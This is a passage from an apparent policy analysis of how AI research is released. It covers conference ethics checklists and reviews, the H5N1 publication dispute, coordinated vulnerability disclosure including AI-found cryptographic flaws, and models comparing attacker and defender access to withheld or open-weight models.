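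One question on the EMNLP checklist asks whether authors discussed any potential risks of their work. For 53% of main-track papers, the answer was not "yes". Jinnath and Zhao treat this as a failure because they believe every author should consider risks. But the answer seems to have been "no" for only 223 of the 1,809 main-track papers, so for most of the others in that 53%, it was probably "not applicable". That may be a fair answer for some papers, such as a study of grammar in a small historical archive.

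The justifications are more troubling. Of the authors who answered "no" to the question about risks, 17% left the explanation blank. Across all the questions, about 45% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or had at most ten words. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a crude measure, because a short explanation can be adequate. The answers they quote include "We don't release or use datasets or models, so licensing does not apply" and, in full, "Not applicable to our work." These examples are not representative, and they come from EMNLP's checklist, so they do not show how NeurIPS authors deal with safeguards.

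Some authors filled in the EMNLP checklist carelessly. In 281 main-track checklists, or 15.5%, an author answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a question that depended on it. For example, an author might say they used no datasets or software and then say they had documented them. The paper's abstract gives 6% instead of 15.5%. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

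Authors may also have an incentive to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a 2023 study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions to language technology conferences, whose authors had filled in an earlier checklist about reproducibility. Some authors gave the same answer to every question, and papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This link may only mean that careful researchers write better papers, but an author who notices it has little reason to answer "no" about safeguards.

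### What ethics reviewers decided

NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020. Ordinary reviewers can flag a paper, and people with relevant expertise then assess it. The published figures are incomplete, and the organisers changed the procedure between years.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged for ethics review | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 9,000 | Total not published; 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
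| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 500 or 474 | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditions |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | None |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | None |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not published | None |

The 2020 organisers sent papers to ethics reviewers only if the technical reviews were strong, according to their account in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a computer science blog post. They required some authors to discuss risks more clearly and others to remove problematic datasets. The blogger could not tell what criteria the organisers had used for the four rejections and warned against rejecting papers because reviewers dislike the question or the result.

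In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, regardless of its technical merit. They wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive" (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*). NeurIPS eventually accepted all eight papers with conditions attached, and rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time. The table excludes the separate datasets track, where reviewers flagged ten papers and NeurIPS rejected one partly on ethical grounds.

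The small number of rejections could mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that reviewers miss them. A 2021 experiment suggests that chance played a large part in which papers were flagged. NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. If reviewers had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882). The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but most papers that one committee flagged were not flagged by the other.

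The ethics reviewers disagreed with one another too. Among papers that received two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35%, and they split in about 26%. In the remaining 39%, neither reviewer cleared the paper. Some of the mistaken flags came from reviewers who disliked how a paper presented its results.

Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. The organisers found some of these late in the process by searching for terms related to surveillance, generated faces and voices, and datasets their creators had withdrawn. Such a search works the same way whether authors are candid or evasive, as the Partnership's separate risk review would need to. But it finds only the dangers the organisers already have in mind.

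The 2022 conference had similar problems. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers had flagged more than 112 without giving a reason. In the datasets track, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers and considered 25 of them serious. Another four had problems so severe that the ethics chairs recommended rejection or further conditions. The published account does not give the final decisions on those four. Even then, participants were asking whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

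A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 total as 474 instead of 500 without explaining the difference. Its ethics chairs welcomed a fall in the share of flagged papers, from 4.4% to 3.8%, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That conclusion is weak because NeurIPS had changed the review form so that main-track reviewers had to name at least one specific concern, which may have discouraged casual flags. The share then rose to 5.5% in 2024 (NeurIPS, 2024), which by the chairs' reasoning would mean that researchers had become less serious about ethics. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers but doesn't give the number of flagged papers.

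Other conferences have also rejected few papers on ethical grounds. NAACL, the North American conference on computational linguistics, attached conditions to seven papers in 2021 and later accepted six of them, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Most of the conditions concerned human participants and the rules for collecting data from websites. The *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) of ACL, the field's main professional association, count 391 flagged papers, 75 of which needed a full ethics review. The reviewers found major issues in 27 and recommended rejecting four more. Nishi and colleagues found that the number of flagged papers at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

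Most of these flags had little to do with release norms. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers raised concerns about consent, copyright, plagiarism and bias as well as misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that ethics reviewers sometimes recommended restrictions on distributing data or code, but do not say how often this happened or whether the authors complied.

### Whether authors change their research

Nishi and colleagues tested whether ethics flags influence research after a conference has turned a paper down. They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of these papers and confirmed 446 by reading both versions. They then checked whether the authors had dealt with the flagged concern.

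| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly to the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| To both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly to procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly to methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the criticised part of their research. In the rest, they made changes such as removing names from data, obtaining consent, adding safety tests or restricting access.

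The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the promises after a rejection. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the authors could expect a new panel to overlook it. Three authors agreed to an interview. One described peer review as "an editorial process", and another had rewritten the introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

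Many flags at NeurIPS turned out to be mistaken, and a mistaken flag gives an author no reason to change the research, so these results do not show that 83% of authors ignored a real danger. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, although reviewers have the most influence over papers that are about to appear. It would miss anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 17% may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The study is still the best evidence so far, and it suggests that authors find it much easier to revise a paper than to change the project behind it.

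The study provides less evidence about releases because Nishi and colleagues grouped decisions about release and access with consent and oversight, under "procedures". At most 71 of the 446 papers (16%) changed anything in this category, so at most 16% changed a release. A direct test would compare what researchers first planned to release with what they eventually put online, for both flagged and unflagged papers. Nobody appears to have done this for any conference.

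Timing may explain much of the result. By the time reviewers see a paper, the team has usually chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues therefore suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper. They also want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the same concern. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) proposes an easier change. It suggests discussing ethical problems in the related work section, because many authors write that section early. Its author doubts that this would make much difference in many cases.

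An early review of every project would need far more people. In 2024, NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers for 958 flagged papers. Two reviews for each paper, the standard in 2021, would have meant about five papers per reviewer, the most NeurIPS asked anyone to take. The flagged papers in 2024 were only about one in eighteen submissions. Disclosing earlier flags would take less work, since it concerns only papers that reviewers have already flagged, but it would work only if authors were honest and conferences cooperated.

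### Releases that never reach a conference

Even a perfect ethics review would cover only the work that researchers submit, and they may already have posted it online. In 2021, NeurIPS ethics reviewers found papers that described attacks on systems in public use, and the authors had not properly warned the organisations responsible for those systems. If such a paper is already online, a reviewer can ask the authors to warn those organisations, but attackers may already have read it.

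Rejection does not keep research out of circulation either. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of about a quarter of the flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and the true share is probably higher because the search was strict. ICLR publishes rejected submissions. NeurIPS keeps them private unless the authors agree to release them, but the authors can post them elsewhere. A rejection also matters much less to a company that wants customers than to an academic.

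Companies can release their models without going through a conference, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion. If either company had submitted a paper, a conference could have asked about safeguards, but it could not have delayed the release. The checklist therefore has more influence over academics who release models alongside papers than over companies that sell access to their own.

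Conference rules may still affect companies indirectly. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS ethics review as a reason for their own internal reviews, which can cover models that nobody intends to present at a conference. Luccioni and colleagues helped run the NeurIPS process, so they had reason to emphasise its influence, and they do not report whether the internal reviews stopped or changed any project.

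## What do publication rules in biology and computer security teach?

Conference rules often come too late to change an AI project. Biologists and computer security researchers have longer experience with dangerous findings, and the Partnership on AI studied both fields before it wrote its 2021 recommendations. In computer security, the norm of warning a product's maker before publishing a flaw works fairly well because the maker can usually repair it. In biology, a dispute over two bird flu papers showed how hard it is to contain a risk once the research is ready to publish, and US policy has since focused on which experiments the government funds. The computer security approach suits some AI cases, but neither field's approach suits the hardest ones.

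### The bird flu dispute

In 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infected people and did not pass easily between them, but about 59% of known human cases were fatal. Scientists disagreed about whether it could ever cause a pandemic, and two teams with US government funding tried to find out. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier reported his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news". His team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team sent one to *Nature*.

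US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board's outside experts advise the government on dual-use biology. It had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). In 2005 it had considered a paper on recreating the 1918 pandemic flu virus and decided not to oppose publishing the details. This time its members agreed that the journals should publish the main conclusion but omit the methods and results that would let others repeat the experiments. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP, 2011) reports that the government endorsed this advice and announced it on 20 December. CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota whose director sat on the board.

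The board's chair, Paul Keim, hoped that a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. He did not expect the details to stay secret forever, and he called the advice "a request to postpone". Opponents of the advice also appealed to public health, because people who monitor bird flu need to know which mutations to look for. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the omitted details to responsible scientists. Fouchier's team disagreed with the board but sent *Science* a revised version anyway. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that both journals held the papers back, although the advice did not bind them.

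In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including those who led both studies, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. According to the NIH, the US health research agency that had funded the work, Fouchier first had to clarify several scientific points. NSABB (2012) said that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence showed how knowing specific mutations could improve surveillance. It added that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely. The board had also considered unpublished epidemiological data and security information, so outsiders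 could not fully check its reasoning.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent the final manuscript abroad, and granted it in April. Unlike the board's advice, this requirement had legal force. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included their methods.

The Partnership on AI later wrote that the reversal made it uncertain whether anyone would have followed the advice to redact. But the journals had waited for months, and one team had already revised its paper. The case suggests that voluntary advice can delay publication when only two teams and two journals are involved and all of them care about their standing with the government. It provides much less evidence about whether the teams and journals would have kept the details secret for years, or whether the promised system for sharing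 them with selected scientists would have worked.

### Why biology moved its checks to an earlier stage

In December 2011, Michael Osterholm, a board member and the director of CIDRAP, suggested reviewing dangerous experiments before anyone carried them out. US policy moved in this direction in 2012, when federal funders began giving extra scrutiny to proposals that involved any of 15 pathogens and toxins and might have any of seven worrying effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Epstein notes that this policy would have caught the ferret experiments at the proposal stage.

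In 2013 the US health department added seven conditions for funding experiments that could make H5N1 spread between mammals. For example, the virus had to be one that could arise naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the question. Researchers also had to expect to share their results widely. Under these rules, the government would decide whether the knowledge was worth having before the experiment took place, and researchers would then publish the results openly.

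The new rules did not settle how to weigh the risks. In 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, a group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had quantified the risks and benefits. A rival group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that this is difficult to do accurately because research often has unexpected results. That October, the government stopped funding certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it worked on a new policy.

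Rules tied to federal money also don't cover privately funded research. In January 2018, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans on making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Evans worked at the University of Alberta in Canada, and Tonix, a US company that wanted to develop a vaccine, funded the work. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. The journal's committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The US funding policy did not apply, because the money was private and horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents. The Partnership on AI cites the case as evidence that biology has not yet settled how to publish responsibly.

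The current US policy dates from 20 July 2026 and replaces rules from 2024, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. It ends federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. A government board will review proposals that may involve such research. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. It still covers only federally supported research, so a privately funded horsepox experiment would remain outside it for now, although a working group will consider rules for private research.

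The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the prohibited research broadly and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would complicate the rules, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy also sets up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not ban AI from hazardous projects. After 15 years of policymaking, biologists still disagree about what counts as too dangerous, a question the Partnership's 2021 white paper also left open for AI.

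### Coordinated disclosure

A security researcher who finds a flaw in software faces a simpler decision. Under the norm of coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the researcher publishes once users can install it. If the maker takes too long, the researcher may publish anyway.

The deadlines vary. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for such reports, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's research team Project Zero gives makers 90 days. If they release a patch in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it. For flaws that attackers are already using, its deadline is seven days.

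Google followed this norm in a case from May 2026 in which AI had probably found the flaw. It discovered that criminals planned to attack a popular open-source tool on a large scale, using a method probably developed with an AI model. Google told the tool's developer, who fixed the flaw before the attack began, according to Quartz (2026). Google then published a report that did not name the tool, the group or the model. Google said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, which is fair because nobody can know how well the attack would have worked.

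### How long should the finder wait?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models a public authority that sets the deadline for disclosing a flaw and a software company that decides when to release the patch. The company pays for the engineering but bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the company, because attacks increase once the flaw is public.

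A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose a patch released after *t* days costs the company *K*/*t* to develop, because faster work costs more. Users lose *a* dollars a day while the flaw is secret and a larger amount, *b*, once it is public. The company bears a share *s* of these losses. If the flaw stays secret, the company minimises

*K*/*t* + *s* × *a* × *t*

and so releases the patch after √(*K*/(*s* × *a*)) days. Society as a whole bears all the losses, so the best time for society is √(*K*/*a*), which is earlier whenever *s* is less than 1.

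Now take some invented numbers: *K* is 3.6 million, *a* is $1,000, *b* is $9,000 and *s* is one quarter.

| Disclosure rule | Patch released after | Engineering cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, until there is a patch | 120 days | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Immediately | 40 days | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |
| After 60 days | 60 days | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

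Immediate disclosure produces the fastest patch but the most harm, because attackers know about the flaw for 40 days before users can protect themselves. With a 60-day deadline, the company finishes the patch on day 60, because an earlier patch would cost it more in engineering than it saves and a later one would expose it to the higher losses.

In Arora, Telang and Xu's full model, the best deadline does not always coincide with the patch, and giving a company more time does not always produce a better patch. People who find vulnerabilities also cannot observe most of the quantities the model uses. But there is some evidence for its central assumption, that disclosure puts pressure on companies. In a 2010 study with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, Arora and Telang found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

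AI may shorten the best deadline. If AI helps more attackers find a secret flaw for themselves, *a* rises, and if it helps companies write patches, *K* falls. Both changes reduce √(*K*/*a*). The newsletter Edge Briefing AI goes further and declares the 90-day window "functionally gone" because AI tools can turn a published patch into a working attack in about 30 minutes. That speed mainly threatens users who are slow to install patches. It does not affect the period before the patch is released, when attackers have no patch to study.

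### Meltdown and Spectre

Coordinated disclosure becomes harder when many companies must cooperate on a fix. In 2017 Project Zero and several academic teams independently discovered two related groups of flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the design of most modern processors. A malicious program could use them to read secrets such as passwords. Project Zero informed the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm that June. Operating system developers and large cloud companies also had to prepare changes, so the participants agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 to disclose the flaws, far beyond the usual 90 days.

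The flaws became public slightly earlier than planned because developers of the Linux operating system work in public, and outsiders noticed their unusual changes. The news site The Register reported on 2 January that Intel's chips had a serious flaw, and the companies published the details the next day. Many smaller cloud providers had received no warning, nor had the US government's computer emergency team, which learned about the flaws from the public reports. The software updates reduced the danger but slowed some computers, and full protection against some variants required new chips.

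The participants had to choose between telling more people, which made a leak more likely, and leaving some users unprepared. They still kept the secret for about seven months, by which time the largest companies had protections ready or nearly ready. This was possible because a small number of companies made most of the world's processors and operating systems, and the finders knew whom to contact.

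### Cryptographic flaws found by AI in 2026

The security norm is harder to apply to cryptography because a weakness may be in a mathematical method that thousands of organisations use. Three cases from 2026 show how differently companies have handled such weaknesses.

In July, Anthropic published the full details of an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, including code to demonstrate it. One of its researchers had developed the attack with an AI model, Mythos Preview. HAWK was still a candidate in a competition run by the US standards institute NIST, which holds such competitions partly so that people will try to break the candidates. Publishing the attack therefore had obvious benefits and exposed few users, if any. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because so many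 new standards were under review.

In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to make attacks easier on RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, when it uses 1024-bit keys. One finding makes it easier to forge signatures and the other to factor keys, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. These longer keys had been available for years, and US government standards had ruled out the shorter ones for new signatures after 2013. But each organisation with old equipment has to replace its own keys, so a private warning to any single maker would not have been enough. A public announcement was a practical way to reach all of these organisations.

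Anthropic and OpenAI were much more secretive about a third set of findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that were designed to withstand quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. Both companies planned to move their own systems by mid-2027.

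*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when it told operators of national security systems to switch immediately. The NSA also briefed Britain's cyber security agency, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was valid but said it posed no immediate threat. Other users had to act on a warning without being able to check it.

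Partial secrecy had drawbacks. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in late November, a group of 21 cryptography experts put up a web page for an unpublished statement, which set off speculation that an AI laboratory had broken RSA. Germany's cyber security agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Potential attackers could also learn from the rumours that there might be something worth looking for. An earlier joint statement might have reduced the confusion, but it would also have given attackers more time before users had switched.

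### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Whether AI researchers can borrow these practices depends on who can respond to a warning and how, what the researchers would withhold, and who can enforce a delay in publication.

| Case | Who can fix it? | Is there a fix? | What is dangerous? | Who can enforce a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | The maker | Usually a patch | Knowledge of the flaw | Nobody, but the finder sets a deadline |
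| Weak cryptography | Every organisation that uses it | Often a newer method | Knowledge of the method of attack | Mostly nobody |
| Bird flu papers | Health agencies and vaccine makers | Only partial protection | Knowledge of the mutations and methods | Funders and export authorities, in part |
| Way around a hosted model's safeguards | The developer | Often, at least for a time | Knowledge of the trick | Nobody, but the finder can set a deadline |
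| Software for realistic fake video | Nobody in particular | Only partial detection | The model and code | Nobody |

Computer security's practice of reporting flaws to the developer applies best to hosted AI models. A researcher who discovers how to get around a hosted model's safeguards can tell the developer, who can then change the model for every user at once. The developer can't change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

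Realistic fake video is at the other extreme. The Partnership on AI observes that it exploits a weakness in human vision, so there is no company to notify. Researchers could warn people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be working on detection, and researchers who vet these claims may be accused of gatekeeping. Even looking for the right people to warn could reveal that the technique exists.

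Without a fix, it is also hard to say when a delay should end. Someone who finds a software flaw can wait for the patch, and the cryptography findings came after NIST had standardised replacements. Keim hoped for better vaccines against bird flu but could not name a date. A team with a new method for fake video would have even less to wait for, since a detector that works today may fail against the next version of the method. The main purpose of a disclosure deadline is to speed up the patch, and it loses that purpose when there is no patch to make.

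AI researchers can often explain an idea while withholding the artefact, such as a trained model, that makes it easy to use. The bird flu teams lacked this option because their ferret viruses were already locked in laboratories, so the dispute was entirely about information. Withholding a model can leave more of the science open than redacting a paper does. The December cryptography case shows the limits of separating the idea from the artefact, because a capable model may produce the dangerous idea again. Anthropic and OpenAI had to protect the findings, tighten security around the models that had produced them, and strengthen the safeguards on their commercial models.

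Enforcement also differs between fields. Biology has funding conditions, and nuclear weapons research has stronger rules. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons can be "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone creates it. Coordinated disclosure in computer security mostly works without legal force because whoever finds a flaw can threaten to publish it. An AI company that discovers a danger in its own model has no other party to threaten, and nobody outside the company may know enough to set it a deadline.

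The advisory board that the Partnership proposed for AI might also have no chance to review work before its release. In 2011 the NSABB could review the papers before publication because two journals had them and were willing to hold them. An AI board could have reviewed the Brown University copy of GPT-2 before its release only if the two students had told the board about their plans before uploading the model.

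## Does withholding a model slow attackers more than defenders?

A company that withholds a dangerous model hopes to give defenders time. This works if attackers have to wait longer than the people who protect hospitals, banks and software. It can backfire if skilled attackers soon find a substitute and small defenders do not. Nobody has measured both delays. The best evidence comes from hacking, where open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Withholding can therefore give defenders some time, but how much this protects them is unknown.

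### What decides whether publication helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a publication is more useful to people who want to misuse it or to people who want to stop them. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, so their answer is only one part of a release decision.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and on whether they can use it. A paper helps only attackers who read it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires.

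Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A leading intelligence agency may be above the zone and a bored teenager below it. The zone also depends on what researchers publish. A new idea helps advanced groups that nearly had it, code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

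The same considerations apply to defenders, who also need a remedy. Publication helps them more if it leads more people to look for a fix, and if an effective fix exists and is cheap to distribute. Software flaws usually do well on all three counts, but locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

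Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock example. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone to get money. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect a cloned voice, but only by monitoring calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

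Shevlane and Dafoe reached this conclusion by argument rather than measurement, and they were thinking mainly of machines that imitate people. If a model finds software flaws, the software's makers can patch them. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, releasing such a model should therefore help defenders more than releasing a voice cloner would, as long as the patches reach users before the attacks do.

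### The marginal-risk test

The Partnership on AI used the idea of marginal risk in its advice to NTIA. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into a test with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
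4. Show what open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against the test and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the danger. Some of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, so they had an interest in a demanding standard of proof. But the test can also count against open models, as the paper's example of fake sexual images shows.

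People made sexual images of others without their consent long before foundation models, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. One Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. Open image models still added to the harm, because someone can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it with people who have no technical skill. A hosted service can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues therefore found a considerable marginal risk. They also thought it was too late to stop open image models from spreading, since many run on a phone or laptop. They recommended acting against versions made specifically for abuse and against the websites that distribute the images.

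Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers already had tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model for it successfully. That rating is now out of date, because it assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and models have since become far better at hacking.

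The test does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice that researchers ignore the prospect of someone else publishing and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They give this advice because, if ten laboratories have similar models, each can truthfully say that its own release would add little, since one of the other nine will publish soon. If they all reason this way, all ten will publish.

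The better approach depends on whether the other laboratories can still be persuaded to withhold their models. Once a comparable model is public, withholding another one protects little, as the marginal-risk test correctly shows. But while all ten models are still private, the same test can lead each laboratory to release its model, even though none of them would have chosen that outcome for the field.

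### Commey's model

Commey asks the question of marginal risk separately for each group of people. In Commey's mathematical model, a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI system chooses one of four policies.

| Policy | What happens |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | The developer hosts the system or admits selected users, and can monitor and withdraw access |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders get the system early, and everyone else gets the weights later |
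| Safeguarded open weights | The developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove |
| Minimally restricted open weights | The developer publishes the weights at once with few safeguards |

The policies affect three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the system. Opportunists misuse whatever is easy to get. There are also many separate defenders, from large companies to volunteers who maintain free software.

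A substitute for a withheld model only has to be good enough for the task. Skilled attackers may steal the weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign laboratory to publish a similar model. Defenders can also wait for the foreign release, but they are unlikely to resort to theft.

Nobody knows when a substitute will arrive, so Commey treats the time as random. Skilled attackers who lack a substitute obtain one at a constant rate, λ_S, and defenders who lack one do so at a constant rate, λ_D. The average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers, which gives an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 a year for defenders, which gives an average of 17 months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each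 route.

### Who has the capability for longer?

Suppose the laboratory chooses controlled access. To compare how long each group has a substitute, Commey gives less weight to the distant future, using a discount rate ρ. A moment of access *t* years from now counts e^(−ρ*t*) as much as a moment today. If a group obtains a substitute at time *T* and keeps it forever, its total discounted time with the capability is

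e^(−ρ*T*) / ρ

Because *T* is random, the next step is to take an average. The probability density for an arrival at time *t* is λe^(−λ*t*). Multiplying this by e^(−ρ*t*) and adding up over all future times gives λ/(λ + ρ). The group's expected discounted time with the capability, *A*, is therefore

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) equals 1 − ρ/(λ + ρ), so it always rises with λ. Skilled attackers therefore have more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

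With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the baseline gives skilled attackers 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, an average difference of about two months. Defenders would still obtain a substitute first about 42% of the time.

This advantage does not by itself make release the better policy. Immediate release would give both groups the maximum of 2.86 discounted years, a gain of 0.95 years for defenders and 0.77 for skilled attackers. It would close the gap between them but also leave attackers with more capability than they would have if the model were withheld. Whether release is an improvement depends on how much harm attackers do with the extra time and how much defenders prevent.

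The comparison also leaves out opportunists, who have almost no way of obtaining a substitute under controlled access, so release would give them nearly the full 2.86 years. It also omits the harm from being unable to recall the weights. Either factor could outweigh everything defenders gain.

### What release adds by a certain date

A government may care more about a particular date than about the whole future. If the model adds *q* to a group's capability, immediate release raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by

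*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

because e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for whichever group finds substitutes more slowly.

Commey gives two examples in which release helps attackers more than defenders. In the first, defenders find substitutes for the model faster than attackers do (λ_D = 1.5, λ_S = 0.2). After a year, release has added 0.82 to attackers' capability and 0.22 to defenders'. In the second, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so release adds 0.68 to their capability and 0.61 to defenders'.

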